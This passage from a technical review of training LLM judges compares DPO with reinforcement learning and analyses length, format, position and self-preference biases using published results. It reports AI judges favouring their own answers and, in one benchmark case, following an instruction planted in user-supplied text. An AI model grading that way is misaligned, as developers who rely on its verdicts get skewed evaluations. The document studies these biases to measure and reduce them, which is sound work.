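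On PPE, DPO made the judge more likely to give the same verdict when the order of the responses was swapped, but no more accurate. Basic reinforcement learning improved accuracy more and consistency less, so the two methods had almost equal consistent accuracy, at 37.3% for DPO and 38.3% for reinforcement learning. J1, the judge trained with reinforcement learning, scored clearly higher on PPE only when its reward also depended on giving the same verdict in both orders. On JudgeBench, every version of J1 scored higher than the DPO judge. The 70B judges had closer scores, and the DPO judge was slightly ahead on RewardBench.

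EvalPlanner also used a different prompt, which asks the judge to plan its evaluation before carrying it out, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave J1 a planning prompt, its accuracy on PPE was 58.9%, compared with 59.2% with its usual prompt.

Fresh training data might explain the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, DPO matched GRPO when the model kept writing new solutions during training. Huang and colleagues tried a coarse version of this for judges by repeating DPO for three rounds with new pairs. On HelpSteer2 the three rounds scored 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2%, so new pairs did not help. On HH-RLHF, whose labels are noisier, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.9%. Think-J's best result on that dataset was 81.1%, presumably from reinforcement learning. But the three rounds refreshed the data far less often than the mathematics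 experiment did, so online DPO might still close the gap for judges.

Qin and colleagues trained judges to pick the best of several computer programs, using labels from unit tests. A 14B judge trained with DPO picked a working program for 81.7% of 131 problems, and a 1.7B judge trained with GRPO averaged 83.4%. The smaller judge did slightly better, but the gap is only about two problems, and the two judges started from different models. Giving more weight to the most useful types of training problem raised the DPO judge's score to 83.2% and the GRPO judge's to 84.7%, gains about as large as the original gap between them.

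### Training in stages

Many recipes combine methods. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B judge, RISE-Judge, with SFT and then DPO. GPT-4o judged labelled comparisons twice, with the answers swapped the second time. When it was right both times, its judgements went into the SFT data. The team kept the remaining comparisons, which were presumably harder, for DPO. The SFT-trained judge wrote six judgements of each, and the team sorted these by verdict. The DPO stage also included an SFT term with a weight of 0.2.

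| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 87.0 |
| SFT only | 87.7 |
| DPO only | 91.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 92.7 |

DPO produced most of the improvement, in line with the results for Con-J and SFR-Judge. Adding the SFT stage improved on DPO alone by only 0.9 points. That figure is approximate because the versions with SFT started from Qwen's base model, while the DPO-only version started from its finished chat model. RISE-Judge matched the 70B SFR-Judge on this benchmark with about 40,000 training examples instead of 680,000. Doubling the DPO data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs brought no clear gain.

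FairJudge, by Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), adds GRPO as a third stage after SFT and DPO. SFT teaches the judge to follow written grading criteria, and DPO is meant to make it ignore irrelevant features such as the order, length and format of the answers. In each DPO pair, the preferred output is a stronger teacher's judgement, and the rejected output comes from the current judge or a weaker one. This gives the judge a better example than it could write itself, but the two outputs also differ in style. In the SFR-Judge experiments, pairs written by two different models produced a slightly worse judge than pairs written by a single model.

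The reward formula in Yang and colleagues' GRPO stage compares each of the judge's outputs with reference scores or labels, so it is closer to an ordinary reward for correct verdicts. They describe the stage as training for consistency between rating single answers and choosing between two, but the formula never compares the judge's output in one format with its output in the other.

They also trained versions of the 8B judge with one stage left out. The table shows agreement with the reference labels in percent:

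| | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Without SFT | 74.1 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
| Without DPO | 75.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| Without GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| All three stages | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

Leaving out DPO lowered scores the least on the first two tests, by 1.1 and 1.2 points, compared with 2.3 and 2.0 for leaving out GRPO. On the third test, leaving out DPO lowered the score the most, by 3.4 points. PandaLM is better evidence than this third test because it has human labels, while the third test comes from the same pipeline as the training data. Each stage also had its own data, so removing a stage removes examples as well as a training method.

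The model's ratings and choices agreed in 60.6% of cases before training and in 65.5% after all three stages. Yang and colleagues give no consistency figures for the versions in between, so the gain could come from any of the stages.

### Where DPO stands in 2026

Research on judges has largely moved to reinforcement learning. Several of the researchers who built SFR-Judge with DPO later built J4R, a 7B judge trained with a variant of GRPO that reduces its sensitivity to the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues found that J4R beat GPT-4o by 6.7% on reasoning tasks. *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge for agents that operate computers, is trained first on a teacher's successful checks and then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

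The best-known recent claim for DPO comes from a company. In February 2026, Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* reported that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had overtaken the closed GPT-5.2 after DPO. Together AI sells fine-tuning and access to open models, and the article advertises both. It split RewardBench 2 into 1,498 training examples, which gave 5,407 preference pairs, and 297 test examples. Judges compared two answers at a time, in both orders:

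| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6 | – |

GPT-OSS beat GPT-5.2 by three test examples, 186 to 183. Untrained Qwen3 also got 186 right, and DPO made it slightly worse. The score counts a tie as a failure, which hurt GPT-5.2. It had 71 ties but chose the worse answer only 43 times, compared with 63 for untrained Qwen3.

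The experiment also trained the model to answer questions rather than to judge answers. Each preference pair contained two answers to a user's question, such as a right and a wrong explanation of flashing lights on a laptop. The resulting judge is a DPO-tuned chat model prompted to judge. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to other data.

Qin and colleagues' 1.7B judge, trained with GRPO, is stronger evidence for small trained judges. On hard programming problems, it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 73.8%. Each run through the test cost $0.23, compared with $106.48 for Claude. On all problems, Claude was slightly ahead, with 86.3% against 84.7%.

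DPO remains attractive where computing power is limited. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) chose SFT and DPO for DeCert, their method in *Judging the Justification*, because these need less of it. They also use DPO on comparisons where all eight sampled judgements are right. A reward for correct verdicts gives GRPO no training signal there, because the advantages are all zero. DeCert instead scores the rationales on whether their claims are supported, whether they cover the main issues and whether they justify the verdict, then pairs the best with the worst. About 3,000 of its 8,000 DPO pairs are of this kind.

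On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the consistent accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B judge rose from 45.2% to 54.1% with SFT, and to 60.0% when DPO was added. For Qwen3-8B, SFT barely changed the score (53.6% to 53.8%), and DPO raised it to 62.9%. Training the Llama judge on pairs of rationales as well as verdicts, instead of verdicts alone, raised its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 39.1% to 42.6%. This gain comes from scoring the rationales, so reinforcement learning might benefit from the same scores.

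Sun and colleagues also list J1's results for a judge of the same size and model family. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small errors and to style, J1 scored 73.4% and the DeCert judge 67.0%. On JudgeBench, J1 scored 42.0% and the DeCert judge 42.6%. This J1 judge was trained without the extra reward for consistency, which had raised J1's JudgeBench score to 45.4%. The two projects also used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

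## Bias towards length, format and position

The term "length bias" covers three separate effects. Models tuned with DPO write longer answers than those they were trained on. Implicit rewards can rank a long answer above an equally good short one. Judges that compare two answers can choose the longer one even when it is no better. The first two effects come partly from DPO's arithmetic, while the third also occurs in judges trained without DPO.

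### Sums over tokens

An implicit reward is β times a sum of log-ratios, one for each token, so small differences add up in a long answer. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.02 on average, a 400-token answer has an implicit reward of 0.8 and a 100-token answer has one of 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap of 0.6 gives the long answer a 65% chance of being better, even though the average increase per token was the same for both. This bias also occurs in practice, so DICE penalises length when it labels new training pairs with implicit rewards.

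The sum can also favour short answers. If displacement has lowered the log-probability of each token by 0.02 instead, the rewards are −0.8 for the long answer and −0.2 for the short one, so the short answer scores higher. Developers who grade with implicit rewards therefore need to check whether length raises or lowers their model's scores.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the same sum makes DPO-tuned models verbose. They say a preferred answer much longer than the rejected one gets an inflated reward and too much influence on training, while a good short answer gets too little. This argument is only partly convincing, because although a long answer does contribute more terms to the gradient, an inflated margin also lowers σ(−m), which reduces the pair's influence.

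Their remedy, SamPO, computes the margin from the same number of tokens in both answers. With answers of 400 and 100 tokens, it draws 100 tokens at random from the long one and uses all 100 of the short one. In the first example above, both rewards would then be about 0.2. Dividing each sum by the answer's length would also remove the advantage, but Lu and colleagues preferred sampling because averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. They report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO on three models of 2.8 to 13 billion parameters.

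### Longer answers after DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much DPO lengthens a model's answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets in which the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in HH-RLHF, and 37.9 and 35.2 tokens in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers, as expected if β keeps the policy near the reference model.

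To counter this, Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF goal and then repeat DPO's derivation. The result is the usual loss with one extra term:

loss = −log σ(m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

Here m is the ordinary margin and |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. With α = 0.01, one of the paper's settings for HH-RLHF, the extra term is 0.5 if the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the pair's weight in the gradient at the start of training falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Pairs in which raters chose the shorter answer therefore influence training more.

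The penalty let the policy move further from the reference model without becoming wordier. Models with a small β and a penalty wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on the summaries. GPT-4 judged these tests, and Park and colleagues describe it as favouring longer answers, so this bias probably doesn't explain the improvement.

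The problem grows when DPO runs for several rounds on the model's own answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7B chat model for three rounds, with an explicit reward model labelling new pairs between rounds. Without a length penalty, the final model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about three times as long as GPT-4's. With a penalty from the second round onwards, they were almost exactly as long as GPT-4's. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 in percent and MT-Bench scores out of 10:

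| | Win rate, raw | Win rate, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4 | 17.7 | 6.59 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6 | 45.5 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.3 | 50.5 | 7.02 |

The unpenalised model has a higher raw win rate than the penalised one, but the penalised model scores higher on both the length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench. The judge in these tests was again a version of GPT-4. A developer who relied on its verdicts without correcting for length would have chosen the worse model.

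These three methods date from 2024, and later projects apply the same ideas at other points. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) used a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of a model, and Gao and colleagues (2026) divided the sum of log-ratios by the number of tokens so far. Neither technique changes how a judge responds to the length of the answers it reads.

### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

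Recent studies of prompted judges disagree, partly because they measure different things. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general chat models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Studies from 2023 had reported large effects, so Norman et al. conclude that length bias is now much smaller, at least with the one grading prompt they used.

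Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a more controlled test. For 50 pairs, a model expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts, and an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. A similar score measures the preference for markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose with the same content. Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges:

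| Judge | Longer answer, Soumik | Length correlation, Norman and colleagues | Markdown, Soumik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 | +0.68 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro show a strong preference for length in one study and none in the other. Soumik's test is more direct, because its pairs differ in length but hardly in content. The natural pairs in MT-Bench also differ in quality, which can hide a preference for length. Correlations so close to 0 for all 21 judges are still surprising. If people's preferred answers are slightly longer on average, as they were in both of Park and colleagues' datasets, even an unbiased judge should show a small positive correlation.

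Other recent evidence suggests that the bias persists. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This figure alone does not prove a bias, since a longer summary may cover more of the article. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) removes that explanation by comparing an answer with a wordier version that has the same meaning. Its judges handle images as well as text, and length swayed them more than the order of the answers did.

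Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared judges with human researchers on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Their regression separated the effect of length from the effects of citations and of content found in only one answer. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly favoured longer answers. The human researchers had no significant preference for longer or shorter answers, and length had little effect on Skywork-Critic-70B, a specially trained judge. Hou and colleagues suggest that this training may be the reason, but one trained judge is too few to confirm it. Skywork-Critic was trained with SFT, so its result isn't evidence about DPO.

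Judges therefore do not always favour length, although many current ones still do. The evidence that some prefer brevity is much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 means that it chose the short answer six more times than the long one in 50 verdicts. The same five judges also usually chose the longer answer when the extra length was useful. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the full version in 88% to 100% of cases.

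Telling a judge to ignore length has little effect. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompt, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

### Preference for formatting

In Soumik's tests, formatting affected verdicts more than length did for four of the five judges. Llama 3.3 70B was a narrow exception. Some of this effect could be reasonable, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it at a similar rate, 53%, but the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the pairs. Two raters are too few to establish how much formatting should count, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large.

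Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Written reasoning also helped a DPO-trained judge resist bias in the next experiment, though there the reasoning was part of the training.

### Biases planted in a judge's training data

Judges can learn a bias from the comparisons they train on. If the better answers in a dataset are usually longer, a judge can do well by choosing the longer one. Ye and colleagues tested how easily this happens by planting biases in Con-J's training data. They used mathematics comparisons in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, so neither length nor style should have affected the verdict.

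To introduce a verbosity bias, the team had GPT-4o rephrase the correct answer without adding information, then appended the result to the original. In the train comparison, the correct answer might become "2 hours 25 minutes. In other words, the journey lasts two hours and twenty-five minutes." To introduce a format bias, the team had GPT-4o rewrite correct answers in a conversational style and wrong ones in a formal style.

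The team varied γ, the share of biased comparisons in the training data. At γ = 1, the rules "choose the correct answer" and "choose the longer answer" fit the training data equally well. The team therefore tested the judges on comparisons with the opposite bias, where the wrong answers were the long or conversational ones. A judge that relied on length or style instead of recognising correct mathematics would fail this test.

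They trained three graders this way: the usual Con-J, a version that gives only verdicts, and an explicit reward model. At γ = 1, all three were over 99% accurate on their training data, so any differences on the reversed test are not due to a grader failing to learn the biased data.

Con-J resisted the planted biases better than the explicit reward model did. It also did significantly better on the reversed test than the version trained without rationales, once the biased share exceeded 20% for format or 33% for verbosity. The two versions had similar accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, so those comparisons alone would not have shown the benefit of training with rationales.

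Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an explicit reward model starts with a new, random output layer, while Con-J keeps the output layer of a model that already has some ability to judge. The second is that learning to write rationales limits how far the model can adapt to a bias in the verdicts, because a rationale about arithmetic depends less on length than a verdict does. This second explanation assumes that the model learns by imitating good judgements, whereas Con-J learned mainly from DPO, so it is more an intuition than a proof. Rationales may also help because they spread the training signal over many tokens, which weakens what the model learns from the verdict, including its bias.

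The experiment is the best evidence that a DPO-trained judge can resist bias in its data, but it covers one 7B model and one subject, mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case because the judge can check calculations in its rationale. When a judge compares essays, it may have no such check to offset a bias towards length.

### SFR-Judge and OffsetBias

EvalBiasBench, a small benchmark, tests judges for six known biases. Each case pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that has a feature judges tend to favor. The wrong answer may be longer, or cite precise figures that are irrelevant or false. It may add related content that the user didn't request, or follow an instruction inside a text the user supplied. It may contain a familiar saying instead of what the user wanted. In the "empty reference" cases, the user asks for something like a summary but forgets to include the article. The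 correct answer is a request for the missing text, and the wrong one is a made-up summary.

Wang and colleagues compared SFR-Judge with other judges on this benchmark. The last column gives their average consistency on six tests, including EvalBiasBench itself, meaning how often a judge kept its verdict when the two answers swapped places. All figures are percentages:

| Judge | All six biases | Length | Empty reference | Consistency |
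|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 76.3 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 66.3 | 58.8 | 69.2 | 71.9 |
| Con-J | 82.5 | 88.2 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 87.5 | 88.2 | 92.3 | 81.6 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 85.0 | 88.2 | 53.8 | 89.0 |
| SFR-Judge-70B | 85.0 | 94.1 | 38.5 | 91.4 |

On the length cases, SFR-Judge-8B was much more accurate than the Llama model it started from. But it was less accurate on the empty-reference cases, and the 70B judge chose the invented answer in most of them. These scores imply only 80 cases, with 17 on length and 13 on empty references, so a single case can change a score by six to eight points.

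Changing the prompt did not raise the untrained Llama model to the level of SFR-Judge-8B. Wang and colleagues tested both models with three prompts, all of which told them to ignore length and order. The Llama model's overall score ranged from 66.3% to 75.0%, while SFR-Judge-8B's ranged from 85.0% to 86.3%.

This resistance to bias seems to depend more on suitable training comparisons than on DPO. OffsetBias, a training dataset from the team that built EvalBiasBench, contains comparisons designed to counter such biases. The judge trained on it, Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, scored higher overall than SFR-Judge, although it learned by SFT and writes no rationales. SFR-Judge's training data also included a dataset from that team, so part of its score may reflect familiarity with this kind of test. But the OffsetBias judge is much narrower. When it rated single answers, its scores had an average correlation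 of 0.27 with the reference scores, compared with 0.68 for SFR-Judge-8B.

### Measuring position bias

Researchers measure the effect of position by showing a judge the same pair of answers in both orders. Suppose a judge's verdict changes with the order on 20 of 100 pairs, so its consistency is 80%. If it picked the answer shown first both times in all 20, it chose the first position in 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60%. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance from 50%, which is 0.10 here. If it instead picked the answer shown first both times in ten of those pairs and the answer shown second both times in the other ten, its position bias would be 0. Its consistency would still be 80%, so a low position bias does not guarantee consistent verdicts.

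On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found position biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Larger and newer models generally had less bias, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4, whose bias of 0.083 was higher than GPT-4o's 0.045.

Repeating a test with the answers in the same order cannot reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test-retest reliability above 0.95, meaning that they nearly always repeated their verdicts on the same input, yet their position biases were 0.192 and 0.125, respectively.

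Soumik found almost no position bias (at most 0.04) in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. That test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. A judge can easily call identical answers a tie, but it may still rely on position when two different answers are hard to rank, so Norman and colleagues' test is more informative about real comparisons.

A common remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. But on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. LLMBar counts every tie as an error, even if one of the two verdicts was right.

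### What balanced training data achieves

If the better answer came first in most training comparisons, a judge could learn to favour the first position. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced the labels in SFR-Judge's data, so that position does not predict the right verdict.

Balanced labels keep DPO from adding a position bias, but they may not remove one that the starting model already has. Suppose a model cannot tell which of two answers is better and writes "A" with a probability of 0.7. With balanced labels, "A" is the right verdict in half of such cases. For verdict-only pairs, the DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of 0, which means no change from the reference model, so the probability stays at 0.7. An SFT term, which SFR-Judge's training includes, would pull the probability towards 0.5 because the judge would be trained to write "A" and "B" equally often.

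Training raised SFR-Judge's consistency from 71.9% to 89.0% for the 8B judge and from 69.3% to 90.1% for the 12B judge. Wang and colleagues did not train a version on unbalanced labels, so it is unclear how much balancing contributed. An early version of the 8B judge was 5.2 points more consistent when the strong teacher, rather than a weaker model, wrote the rejected judgements. A judge that gets better at telling answers apart also has fewer close calls in which position can decide.

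DPO alone does not guarantee this improvement. Con-J's 79.8% is no better than GPT-4o's result, while Skywork-Critic-70B reached 89.2% without DPO. J1 uses a more direct method, training on both orders with reinforcement learning and rewarding matching verdicts.

### Searching for unlisted biases

Tests such as EvalBiasBench cover only biases that someone has already noticed. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automate the search for others. The process starts with seven known biases and repeats these steps up to four times:

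1. A teacher model rewrites the wrong answers in RewardBench so that each displays a known bias but remains wrong.
2. The judge compares them with the correct answers and explains its verdicts. When it makes a mistake, it has to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names possible new biases and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to display each new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

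The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models prompted to act as judges. They included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. These biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 points across the models. However, any increase in the error rate counts as confirming a bias, so some may be due to chance.

Length also plays a larger part than Lai and colleagues conclude. The rewritten answers were longer than the originals, so they cut them back to about the original length and tested two judges again on RewardBench:

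| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten | Rewritten and shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, error rate | 24.9 | 46.4 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B, error rate | 34.7 | 54.7 | 36.1 |

They emphasise that errors remained above the original level. But shortening the answers removed more than 85% of the increase for both judges. Cutting off the end of an answer can also remove the biased content or leave the answer visibly incomplete, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length, and the true share of the increase due to length is probably smaller.

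Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. The wrong answers in its 1,178 pairs are only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length has less influence. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of the pairs, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so in 20.4%. These error rates don't estimate how often the judges fail in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, misjudged with the answers in either order.

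Finally, they tested whether DPO could reduce the biases. The teacher rewrote the rejected answers in UltraFeedback to display the biases it had found, and DPO trained two models to prefer the original good answers. These were preference pairs of answers, not judgement pairs, so the resulting models are DPO-tuned chat models that serve as prompted judges. The table gives their error rates on RewardBench in percent:

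| | Mistral-7B, all | Mistral-7B, safety | Llama-3.1-8B, all | Llama-3.1-8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.3 | 13.6 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| DPO on ordinary UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 17.8 |
| DPO on rewritten UltraFeedback | 13.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 15.4 |

Training on ordinary preference data made both models worse judges, while training on the rewritten data left them about one point better than before. Most of the improvement came from reasoning questions, and both models still made more errors on safety questions than before training. The untrained Mistral's error rate is 14.3% in this table but 34.7% in the length test, so the two experiments presumably used different procedures. Comparisons within this table are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the experiments. The results in this table suggest that DPO can increase or reduce a judge's biases,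 depending on the rejected answers.

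## Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs above others that people consider equally good. Without that human judgment of quality, a judge that correctly prefers its own better answer would look biased. Nearly all the evidence comes from prompted judges, and only one experiment in this section tests a DPO-trained judge.

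### Separating bias from merit

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times, while neutral graders prefer its answers 55 times. The judge then favours itself by 15 points. These totals could arise as follows:

| | Judge's answer is better | Other answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own answer | 50 | 20 |
| Judge picks the other answer | 5 | 25 |

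The judge wrongly picked its own answer 20 times and wrongly rejected it 5 times, a difference of 15. A judge that made 20 mistakes of each kind would score 0, so a judge can score low without being accurate.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this difference the DBG score. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as neutral graders, or gold judges, and took the majority verdict. In a check on AlpacaEval, people agreed with the gold judgements 74% of the time.

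The score also depends on the quality of the competing answer. If δ is how much better the judge's own answer truly is and b is the judge's bias towards it, the Bradley-Terry model gives a score of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). A bias of 0.5 produces a score of 12 percentage points when the two answers are equally good, but only 2 when the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3).

Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the DBG score was 2.6 for the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 4.8 for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 0.6 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Reasoning therefore did not remove the bias. QwQ's low score is weak evidence of fairness because the gold judges already preferred its answers 92.4% of the time.

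### Uncertain judges can look biased

Chen and colleagues also found that larger models had lower self-preference scores, from 41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct down to 2.1 for the 14B version, and they recommend larger judges. But a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones picks its own about half the time, which looks like bias if its answers are usually worse. When Llama-3.1-8B compared its own answers with the 70B model's, it picked its own in 49.5% of cases, while the gold judges picked the 8B model's answers in 27.9%. The difference gives it a score of 21.6, and choosing at random would have given 22.1.

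The same problem affects an experiment on writing style. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one lively style, the 8B model's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that a uniform style reduces self-preference, but the judge picked its own answers about as often after the rewriting (49.8%) as before (49.5%). The score fell because the gold judges preferred those answers 42.6% of the time, up from 30.8%.

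Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. In the example above, the judge picked its own worse answer in 20 of 45 cases (44%). If it also picks the substitute in 18 (40%), only 4 percentage points are due to authorship.

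Applied to the responses and gold labels that Chen and colleagues had released for AlpacaEval, the control reversed the trend with size. The table shows percentages for the Qwen2.5-Instruct models:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks its own worse answer | 49.8 | 48.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Excess over substitute answers | −0.2 | −0.4 | −2.3 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |

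The small models made many mistakes but did not favour their own answers. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but a growing share of them came from favouring their own answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) reports a similar pattern on reading comprehension. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers the winner 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%, while weaker models underrated theirs.

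Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experimental designs, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some large effects remained, such as an excess of 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The control assumes that the substitute answers are about as bad as the judge's own. This is reasonable for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but less so for open-ended requests, where an answer can lose narrowly or badly. The control also changes only the explanation for the errors, so a developer who uses the judge still gets the wrong verdict, whether the judge erred because it wrote the answer or because it was uncertain.

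### Comparing answers of equal quality

A different approach is to look only at answers of about equal quality, where a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. This scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human labels.

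Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured bias as the share of pairs in which the model picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often the judge picked a designated answer both times when comparing other models' answers. For Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, the bias was 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so Claude favoured other models' answers.

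Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat had the strongest bias towards itself, even though it identified the better answer in 87% of pairs with a clear difference in quality. Two of the negative results mean little, because DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking identified the better answer in only 55% and 51% of those easy pairs.

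Yang and colleagues say that their baseline removes general preferences for style or length, but its definition does not support this. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, and it therefore corrects for inconsistency. If a judge favors bullet points and writes more of them than other models do, the measure still counts this as self-preference.

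The quality scores are also rough. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. In a check on deliberately difficult pairs, the labels of equal or unequal matched those of human experts 79.8% of the time. The overall results are more trustworthy than the results for each kind of task, because two tables in the paper give conflicting task-level figures for the same models.

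### Recognising its own answers

One possible cause is that a judge recognises its own writing and favours it for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small number of examples to change how well they recognised their own summaries. Self-preference rose linearly with this ability.

Mahbub and Feng then examined cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right. They asked each judge separately which of the two answers it had written. Judges tended to favour the wrong answers they recognised as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. This doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference, because a model asked which answer it wrote may pick the one it agrees with.

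To test the cause more directly, they disguised authorship by replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality. The table gives results in percent for four of the judges:

| Judge | Recognises its own answers | Rejects its own wrong answer | Rejects it after two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
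| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.2 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |

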